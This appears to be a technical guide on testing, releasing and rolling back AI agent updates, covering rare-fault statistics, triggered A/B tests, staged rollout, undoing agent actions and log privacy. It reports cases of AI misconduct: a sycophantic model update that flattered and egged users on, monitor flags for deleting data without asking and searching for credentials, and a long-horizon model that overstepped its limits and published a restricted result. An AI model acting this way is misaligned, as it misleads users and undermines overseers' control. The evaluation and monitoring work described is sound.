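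- The audit had to find any fault that occurred at least ten times in the sample.
- There were at most ten kinds of unknown fault.
- The total chance of missing any fault above the threshold could be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% equally among ten kinds of fault allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. The threshold θ is therefore the rate at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 replies) = 0.005

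A sample of 700,000 will reliably contain at least ten occurrences of a harm if the expected number is 20, which is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. An expected number of ten would not be enough, because the sample would then contain fewer than ten occurrences 46% of the time by chance.

The limit of ten kinds of fault is arbitrary, but increasing it to a hundred would raise the threshold only to 3.4 per 100,000. The sample size matters much more. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay before GPT-5.4's release, and a sample of that size would give a threshold of 10 per 100,000 under the same rules.

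The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a fault that occurs ten times. This is a strong assumption, since the audit has to detect ten odd replies among 700,000 and group them together. If it detected only half the occurrences of each fault, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it classed a kind of misbehaviour as harmless, a larger sample wouldn't help. The researchers could test the audit on only one new fault, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

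Even a fault below the threshold can do a lot of harm on a large service. At a billion replies a day, a fault in 2.8 of every 100,000 replies would occur 28,000 times a day.

### Thirty-four flags against 73

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol is based on about a hundred flags. The system card reports that Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and Sol received 73, on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Severity 3 covers actions such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the approximate number of tasks but not the number of flags, which readers need to judge how certain the difference is.

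The ratio is 73 / 34, or about 2.1. If the flags are independent, the standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/34 + 1/73) ≈ 0.21

so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 3.2. Astra's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 69% lower than Sol's. If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 comparisons. The simulation could detect the difference because these flags are fairly common, at 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks. By the formula above, about 30,000 tasks would have given 80% power.

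The interval covers only the chance variation from having so few flags. Several other errors could be larger:

- **Related flags.** Some flags may share a cause, such as one employee's repeated requests to change the same database. If they came in groups of four, the interval would widen to about 0.95 to 4.8, which includes no difference at all. A paired analysis might narrow it, since both models worked on the same tasks.
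- **Missed misbehaviour.** The difference would disappear if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That would be a big gap in detection, but in OpenAI's other tests, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra.
- **False flags.** If 20 of each model's flags were mistakes, the real counts would be 14 and 53, and the ratio would be 3.8. False flags shared by both models therefore make the improvement look smaller than it is.
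- **Differences from real work.** The interval leaves out any effect of Astra's evaluation awareness or of mistakes by the tool simulator. OpenAI also included only tasks with at least one tool call and a recoverable workspace.

The total also doesn't show differences between kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor sorts flags into 11 categories, so Astra's 34 severe flags average about three per category, too few to compare. Milder flags are common enough to measure precisely. They appeared in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, so Sol's rate was 1.43 times Astra's, with an interval of about 1.39 to 1.47, again assuming independence. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords or access keys, became more frequent with Astra.

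Neither model received a severity-4 flag, the level used for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, either model could still take such actions in up to 5.5 of every 100,000 tasks, even if the monitor never missed one. The simulation therefore can't show which model is safer in this respect.

### Oversampling risky requests

The shop can find more leaks in the same number of conversations by choosing conversations where leaks are likely. Suppose every leak occurs when a customer asks about a gift, because the order then contains two people's addresses. Gift conversations are 5% of the traffic and leak at a rate of 40 per 100,000 conversations, so the overall rate is 2 per 100,000.

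A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about two leaks. If the shop instead replays 50,000 gift conversations and 50,000 others, it should see about 20. It then weights each group by its share of real traffic:

0.05 × 20 / 50,000 + 0.95 × 0 / 50,000 = 2 per 100,000

This estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of a million conversations. The shop would need ten weeks of stored requests to find 50,000 gift conversations.

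Oversampling gives less information about everything else. If 50,000 ordinary conversations contain no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate among them is still 6 per 100,000 by the rule of three, about twice the limit from a random sample. A single leak there would nearly double the overall estimate. Oversampling is therefore a good way to measure a fault the shop already understands, but it makes unexpected faults harder to find.

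Dobi and colleagues do this every day at Pinterest, where a model gives each item a risk score. They sample high-scoring items more often and correct for the oversampling with weights. In three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. They also give every item some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations that the risk model misses.

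Oversampling risky items too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the sample and made the interval roughly 1.6 times as wide as with no risk scores, because a few violations with low scores had enormous weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the items into groups and then favouring risky items within each group, which gives some protection when the scores are unreliable.

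### Making the model fail more often

A model that answers a request safely once may give a harmful answer to the same request on a later try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

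To avoid sampling so many answers, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, a technique called steering. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing that text and q is the unsafe version's. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimate for the original model is

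(100 / 500) × (1 / 2,000) = 1 in 10,000

A set of 500 ordinary samples would have contained no harmful answer 95% of the time. The researchers' estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This is the same reweighting that performed so badly on old agents' logs, but here the researchers can design the sampling model to resemble the original. The two models' outputs must still overlap. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces.

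The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a business that rents its model doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They also found that the probability of a harmful answer to one request is a poor predictor of the probability for similar requests. For one question about spreading prejudice, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

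Other methods avoid building an unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, using only a model's replies. If 10% of prompts produce replies above some length, 10% of those produce replies above a greater length, and 20% of those exceed the final limit, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. They used as few as 200 replies for an estimate. But the method needs a fault that comes in degrees, such as excessive length, and an address leak has no obvious halfway stage. Eshra and colleagues also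 generate their prompts artificially, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a fault will occur in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The shop can also try to use near misses to predict failures it hasn't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, even if the request hasn't yet done so. They then estimate the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

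Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose one request in 100 has a leak probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The left side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase gives 5.2 for one request in 10,000 and 3.9 for one in 100,000. The worst request in a week of traffic should therefore cause a leak about 2% of the time, although the shop tested only 1,000 requests.

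Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

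Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling many answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of *any* harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the requests were rewordings of only 309 originals and were split at random, so nearly every request in the 70% had a close relative in the 30%.

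Extrapolation depends on future requests resembling the tested ones, and on risk rising smoothly from ordinary requests to the worst. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of requests change, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method would also miss a fault that only one exact condition triggers. If the candidate leaks an address only when an order contains exactly 100 items, a test set without such an order will contain no near misses from which to predict the leak.

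## Moving to live users and rolling back

A shadow run or a replay can show what the candidate would do, but the customers in the log were responding to the old agent. The shop has to let the candidate serve some customers to find out how they react to it and whether they are better off a month later.

### What only live use can show

Simulated customers fill only part of this gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. Many of the models also rated the agent more favourably than people did. A candidate that wrongly refuses refunds could therefore do well in simulation but badly with real customers, who are more likely to argue.

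Offline tests are still useful for deciding which versions to try on customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes ten live versions of a Nubank agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline checks generally got higher satisfaction scores. The two best had failure rates about 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline's and satisfaction scores about 37 points higher. But Nubank had used the offline checks to drop unpromising versions, so these results can't show whether it dropped any good ones.

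Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing frustrated customers to people and keeping the easy cases. The shop should therefore also compare how many requests each version resolves by itself.

Some effects take weeks to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but 2.5% later.

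The exceptions include changes to quality, and an agent update is usually a change to quality. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches but gradually came back less often. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Similarly, a refund agent that pays too easily may make customers happier for a month, until people who make false claims hear about it. The shop can watch for this by keeping a small random group of customers on the old agent for several months after the release.

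### Comparing only the requests that could differ

Most updates change only a few of an agent's decisions, which makes their effect hard to see in an ordinary A/B test. Suppose the candidate acts differently on 5% of requests and raises the success rate on those by 4 percentage points. The overall improvement is

0.05 × 4 = 0.2 percentage points

If 80% of requests succeed, and the shop again accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, each group needs

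n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.002² ≈ 627,000 requests

With one request per conversation and traffic split equally, this would take more than 12 weeks.

*Triggered analysis*, which Deng and Hu used for rare search features, shortens the test by including only the requests on which the two versions would act differently, a condition called the *trigger*. To identify these requests, the shop runs the candidate in shadow for customers whom the old agent serves, and the old agent in shadow for customers whom the candidate serves. Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, describe the same method for search at Spotify, which sends each query to both models and discards the queries that get identical results.

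Among triggered requests the improvement is the full 4 points, so each group needs only

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.04² ≈ 1,570 triggered requests

Since one request in 20 triggers, the shop has to serve about 31,000 requests in each group to collect them. That takes four or five days.

This gain is smaller in total traffic than in the number of records analyzed. For a 10% trigger rate, Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* concludes that the test needs roughly 100 times fewer observations, but it counts only the triggered ones. Because only one customer in ten triggers, the total traffic needed falls by a factor of ten. In the refund example, the number of records in the analysis falls by a factor of 400 and the length of the test by a factor of 20.

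The method can still change a decision. When Wayfair added AI-written summaries of customer reviews to its product pages, the rate at which customers added products to their carts changed by −0.01% in a comparison of about 4.2 million customers per group. Only about a third of those customers had scrolled far enough to see a summary, and among them the rate rose by a statistically significant 0.20%.

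Running both versions on everything may be too expensive for a large service. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, describe a retail platform where it would cost tens of millions of dollars. They instead ran both versions on 10 to 70 observations per product and estimated how often the versions differed for that product. Over 92 updates, this reduced the average standard error by 36% and raised the number of significant results from 21 to 31. A small sample makes the estimated effect too small, but this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

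The shop also has to report that the 4 points apply only to the requests in the analysis, and that the benefit to all customers is still 0.2 points. For a simple success rate, multiplying the first figure by the trigger rate gives the second, but Schultzberg and Ankargren warn that the conversion is notoriously difficult for some other measures. They recommend using triggered results mainly to learn the direction of a change.

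### When a triggered comparison is valid

*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states two assumptions behind triggered analysis. Assigning a customer to one version or the other must not affect whether a request triggers, and it must not affect the outcome of a request that doesn't trigger.

The shop therefore has to apply the same trigger in both groups. If it saves money by not running the candidate for customers whom the old agent serves, it can't tell which of their requests would have triggered. Comparing the candidate's triggered requests with all of the old agent's requests would be misleading, because requests on which two agents disagree are probably harder than average. *Zero to Hero* (2021) deals with experiments that have this "one-sided triggering". Wayfair suggests giving more weight to customers in the old agent's group who resemble the triggered ones, but this can't correct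 for differences that the shop hasn't recorded.

Counting the triggered requests in each group can reveal whether assignment affects the trigger. With 50,000 requests per group, the shop expects about 2,500 triggered requests in each. If it finds 2,700 in the candidate's group and 2,500 in the old agent's, the difference of 200 has a standard error of about √5,200, or 72. If assignment had no effect on the trigger, a gap this large would occur only about once in 180 tests. For the refund agent, a likely cause is that the old agent, running in shadow, read some order records after the candidate had already paid the refunds. Schultzberg and Ankargren report that badly designed trigger conditions are the most common reason for unbalanced groups at Spotify.

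The shop should also compare the requests that didn't trigger, because a slower or colder candidate can lose customers even when both agents take the same action. Wayfair routinely runs this check in its triggered analyses and always measures speed on the whole population.

Passing this check doesn't prove much in a short test. After 31,000 requests per group, about 30,000 on each side haven't triggered, and the 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±0.64 points. The shop hopes to find a total benefit of 0.2 points, so slower replies could do harm about three times as large as the benefit without failing the check. The shop can use the triggered result to learn quickly whether the candidate's new decisions are better, and keep the test running to find out whether customers as a whole are better off.

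### Random outputs and long conversations

Because an agent's actions vary from run to run, some requests will trigger even though the update didn't affect them. Suppose this noise floor adds 4% of requests to the 5% that the update affects, for a trigger rate of 9%. The comparison stays valid because the extra requests are equally common in both groups and show no difference on average, but they dilute the effect again. The traffic needed is roughly the trigger rate times the 627,000 requests of the ordinary test, so it rises from 31,000 to about 56,000 per group.

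To keep the trigger rate low, the shop should compare only the agents' actions, not their wording. It could also use an earlier shadow run to find the types of request on which the agents differ by more than the noise floor, and analyse only those types. The type depends only on the customer's message, so the groups should stay balanced. However, each type will also include many requests on which the agents agree.

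In a conversation with several turns, only the divergence point, where the agents first disagree, is a fair trigger, because the two groups' conversations develop differently after it. If the candidate refunds a lamp at once, the conversation may end there, while the old agent's request for a photograph may lead to three more turns. Analysing every turn on which the agents disagree would therefore compare different kinds of turns. The shop should include each conversation from its first disagreement onwards and count all later turns, including those on which the agents agree.

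The same reasoning applies to customers who come back. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes how LinkedIn counts all of a user's activity after that user has triggered, including on days when the changed feature doesn't appear. The experiment can have a different effect on those days. If the candidate wrongly refuses a customer on Monday, she may be harder to satisfy when she writes about something else on Tuesday.

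The shop should therefore assign customers, not single conversations, to versions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports tests that did this, after a check that the groups had similar traffic and escalation rates. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes coding-agent tests that assigned each new conversation separately, so one person could use several versions within two or three weeks. That is acceptable if people rate each conversation as it ends, but it wouldn't work for complaints over a 30-day period, because the shop couldn't tell which version had caused them.

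### When users prefer the worse version

An A/B test can be accurate and still support the wrong decision if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most offline tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

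The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm. It started restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable.

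OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The update's training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the A/B test, so a larger or triggered test would only have made the favourable result more certain.

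The shop could make the same mistake, since customers will happily accept refunds that the rules forbid. It needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether the customer is pleased, such as a reviewer's check of refunds against the rules. Side-by-side records also help when a tester has only a vague objection, because reviewers can count how often the same fault appears in a few hundred pairs of replies. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems with behaviour even if the A/B results look good.

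### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a small share of customers and increases that share as evidence builds up. Nubank gives new versions 1–5% of traffic while it watches satisfaction, errors, escalations to people, and the share of requests that customers resolve without human help.

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, offer a way to calculate each share. The operator sets a budget for the total harm the release may do, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. If R is the total effect on everyone who has received the update, with losses counted as negative, and B is the budget, also negative, the rule is

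P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

At each stage, the method uses the results so far to find the largest group of users that can receive the update while still meeting this guarantee. It stops the release if the budget appears to be used up. Otherwise, it raises the share of users with the update until it reaches half, where a comparison between the two groups is most precise.

As a simplified example, suppose the shop will accept 100 lost successes, with a 5% chance of losing more at any stage. Before the release, it expects no change in the success rate, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the candidate serves m customers, the standard deviation of the total loss is about √((0.02m)² + 0.32m), where 0.32m is the ordinary variation between customers. Setting 1.645 times this equal to 100 gives m ≈ 2,700, or 2.7% of a week's traffic. If the groups do equally well in the first week, the shop's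 uncertainty about the candidate falls from 2 points to about 0.7, and it can double the candidate's group in the second week.

This budget covers average losses, so it doesn't protect against a rare disaster, such as an address leak, that does far more harm than one failed conversation. The shop also needs a rule that one confirmed case of this kind stops the release. It should write down all its stop rules in advance and name someone who is on duty and allowed to apply them, because people find reasons to continue once a release is under way.

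Changing the candidate's share of traffic during a test can also create a false result. Suppose both agents succeed 80% of the time in the first week, when the candidate has 5% of the traffic. In the second week, the shop raises that share to 50%, and a courier strike lowers both success rates to 70%. Over the two weeks combined, the candidate's success rate is 71% and the old agent's is 77%, although they were equally good in both weeks. The candidate's rate is lower because it handled most of its conversations during the strike. The shop has to compare the agents within each week and then average the differences.

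### Looking at the results every day

During a staged release, a team will want to check the results often and stop as soon as something looks wrong. But an ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team runs it once. Each extra check raises the chance that random variation alone will cross the threshold, and a team that stops at the first crossing won't see the result drift back.

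At Netflix, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how often repeated testing gives false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, they simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of the comparisons. Their own sequential test, which allows any number of checks, gave none.

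One way to build such a test is to divide the 5% among all possible looks. On day k, the shop would use a significance level of

0.05 × 6 / (π² k²)

This gives 3.0% on the first day, 0.76% on the second and 0.34% on the third, and the sum never exceeds 5% however long the test runs. Lindon and colleagues use a tighter method based on the same kind of guarantee. At any given moment, it is less precise than a method valid for a single look. After 5,000 observations, its range of uncertainty around a distribution is about twice as wide, so matching the single-look precision would take about four times as much data.

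Netflix compares whole distributions because an average can hide a serious fault. If a new version makes films start slightly faster for most people and much more slowly for a few, the average may not change, but those few may leave. The shop could compare refund amounts the same way, to catch a candidate that pays slightly less in most cases and far too much in some.

The test also needs a rule for ending when nothing is wrong, or a good update would stay in testing forever. Netflix's test stops and raises an alarm when the range of uncertainty excludes zero, and approves the update when the whole range lies within a tolerance the developers chose beforehand.

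In one Netflix release, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it detected a bug that stopped some films from playing after about 11 seconds. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that Netflix can shorten these tests further by adjusting for predictable differences between devices.

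The shop can't expect to be this fast. It has about ten conversations a minute, so at a 5% share the candidate handles one every two minutes. A complaint may arrive 30 days later, so for early warnings the shop has to rely on things it can measure immediately, such as tool errors, refund amounts and the share of customers who ask for a person.

### Faults that passed the small groups

Staged release works best at catching faults that affect many people from the start. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company normally uses benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups before a wider release, but none of these stopped the faults.

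The first appeared on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. If those requests had failed 20 percentage points more often than usual, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points. Detecting even a 0.2-point change takes 627,000 requests per group.

On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. No new model or prompt had gone out, so a canary release used only for agent updates wouldn't have covered the change. An operator has to keep running its quality checks after a release, and Anthropic has since decided to run them continuously on its live systems.

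The harm was also uneven, which the average didn't show. Once a server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Recording the server type and counting bad answers per user would have made this pattern easier to see.

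The other two faults appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token, and whether this happened depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right final answer. With all three faults active at once, users' reports seemed to follow no pattern, and the same happened with the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

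Anthropic reversed the change behind the stray characters on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4. It reversed the third change on September 4 for one model and on September 12 for another, which seemed from users' reports to have the same fault. It also reversed that change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault in that model. When a change is easy to reverse, it is sensible for an operator to return to a version that worked without first proving the cause.

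### Undoing what the agent has done

Rolling back is harder when an agent has changed something outside itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The table applies them to the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy | Editing a private note |
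| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ordering a replacement that can still be cancelled |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying a refund that the customer would have to return |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a customer someone else's address |

An action is exactly restorable only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, the operator can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Applying the classes takes judgement. When Sufi, with the help of an AI system, reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings for real tools, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a more serious class.

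Restoring a saved copy can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit text files, sometimes followed by another person's edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line.

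Suppose the candidate enters a wrong delivery address on Monday and the customer corrects it on Tuesday. If the shop restores Sunday's database on Wednesday, it will lose the correction, along with every real order since Sunday. It is safer to go through the candidate's logged changes and reverse each one only if the record still contains what the candidate wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, this rule restored the old value when nobody had changed the record since, and otherwise left the newer value.

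When the operator can't restore the exact earlier state, they can run a *compensating action*, such as cancelling an order that can't be deleted. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each tool call before running it and pairs tools with compensating actions. On a rollback, the system looks up the action for each logged call and runs it. If it can't find one, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous, because a missing entry may only mean that nobody wrote one. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown tool as irreversible.

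*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that when an agent makes a mistaken payment through an outside company, the operator usually has only a compensating action and an idempotency identifier, a label that makes a repeated request count once. During a rollback, the old agent takes over conversations that the candidate began. If both versions use the same identifier for the same refund, the payment system will reject a second payment. Nubank requires all its action tools to be safe to repeat, because models may retry a call when a result is unclear.

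Compensation is even harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. It also recommends that operators decide in advance which actions they can't compensate for, and require explicit permission for those. During the canary stage, the shop could also hold the candidate's refunds for a day before paying them, so that stopping the release would cancel the unpaid ones. However, customers might react differently to a delayed refund, which would make the test less realistic.

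Restoring the old prompt and model can leave the candidate's notes in memory, where they still affect the old agent. For example, the candidate might write "eligible for immediate refunds" in the notes on 300 customers before the shop restores the old agent. The old agent would then read those notes and start paying refunds that it would previously have refused.

*ChronoMem* (2026) reports that current agents usually only add to their memory or overwrite it, which makes a faulty entry hard to undo. It proposes snapshots and a version history so that an operator can restore an earlier state. The shop would still want to keep the correct notes written since the snapshot, so each note should record which version of the agent wrote it and which conversation it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends similar links between outside actions and the records that justified them. With these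 links, the shop can trace a bad note to the refunds based on it and check only those. The survey found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offer any way to roll back.

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises operators to test a new model on the memory the old one left behind, and to keep the source material so that they can rebuild the memory if necessary. Before a release, it is also worth testing the old agent on memory written by the new one, because a rollback won't work if the old agent can't use that memory.

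### Pausing a model and bringing it back

In 2026 OpenAI had to stop using an unreleased model that could work on hard problems by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had first given the model to a limited number of its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model sometimes acted outside its limits in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. It kept trying when it met obstacles that usually made earlier models give up.

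Limited use allowed OpenAI to notice the problem and pause access, but OpenAI couldn't undo everything the model had done. In one case, the model published a result that its instructions restricted to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that checks all of a task's steps together and can pause the task, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each one looks harmless. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

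This replay was a reasonable condition for letting staff use the model again, but it tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly through chance and partly because OpenAI couldn't rebuild each situation exactly. OpenAI therefore restored only limited access and kept the monitor running. By July 20, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

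## Privacy of the logged conversations

An operator can replay a past failure only if it has kept the conversation. Support conversations contain names, addresses and complaints that customers meant only for the shop. Keeping more of them improves the comparison between the old and new agents, but it also means a leak would expose more private information.

### What a second run adds

Most support systems already log conversations, but in a shadow run more systems read them. The lamp customer's message goes to the old agent's model and to the candidate's, which a different company may run. The interceptor, the tool simulator and the judge model may each read or store part of it too. These systems' providers may keep copies for different lengths of time. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes text sent through its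 API from its logs after 30 days, and never stores it for businesses with a zero-retention agreement. The shop should check a new supplier's terms before sending it any conversations.

The candidate's output can also contain new guesses about a person. Suppose the old agent asks the customer for a photograph, while the candidate writes in its notes that she seems elderly, confused and possibly making a false claim. The shop now holds a new accusation, which she can't dispute because she never saw it. A more capable model may infer more from the same message, so this risk can grow with each update.

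Tool results often contain data about people who never wrote to the shop. A gift order has the recipient's address, and a delivery record may name the neighbour who took in the parcel. If the candidate looks up more records than the old agent, it copies more of these people's data into the log, even though it changes nothing.

Replay also gives the shop a reason to keep everything for longer. The shop could keep just a short summary and the refund amount for ordinary support work, but a faithful replay requires the full context and a snapshot of the customer's records, including an address she may since have corrected or deleted.

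### Deleting records and hiding identities

The simplest safeguard is to delete conversations quickly. But with a 30-day limit, the shop would lose each record just as it learned whether the customer had complained again. It also couldn't accumulate the 50,000 gift conversations it wanted for its test of address leaks, because collecting them would take ten weeks.

A live shadow run poses less of a privacy problem than a replay, because the shop can grade both agents within a day, add the grades to running totals and delete the text. It can keep those totals for the 24 weeks needed to detect a doubling of the leak rate. But it can't use them to test next month's candidate on the same requests. As a compromise, the shop could keep a random 1% of conversations for a year, which would give it about 52,000 to replay through later candidates. Even if a candidate leaked no addresses in all 52,000,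 its leak rate could still be as high as 5.8 per 100,000.

Removing identifiers lets the shop keep conversations with less risk. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and identifying information before using any ChatGPT conversation. For an agent with tools, crude removal makes the test unreliable. If the software deletes the order number, the candidate can't look up the order. If it replaces every address with the same placeholder, nobody can tell when the candidate has given one customer another's address. Odd placeholders might also make the candidate suspect that it is being tested.

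It is better to replace each name, address and order number with a realistic invented one, and to use the same replacement in the message, the notes and the copied database. If a candidate then leaks an address, the address will be an invented one, and the shop can still count the leak. The shop also needs a stable code for each customer to calculate the clustered standard errors. But this code links all of a customer's conversations, which makes the customer easier to identify. Free text can also identify a customer who gives no name, for example if she writes that the lamp broke at the mayor's wedding on Saturday.

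Data treated this way is called *pseudonymised*. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice affirmed that such data can count as personal data in some circumstances, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The shop holds the key that links codes to customers, so it should assume that its own copy is personal data.

### Letting fewer people read the log

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a conversation, but it slows the search for faults. Anthropic reported that its privacy controls slowed its investigation of the faults of August 2025. In the paired test on 10,000 conversations, reviewers had to read only the 700 in which the agents acted differently. The shop can give a few trained reviewers access to those conversations, record each time they open one, and keep the rest closed.

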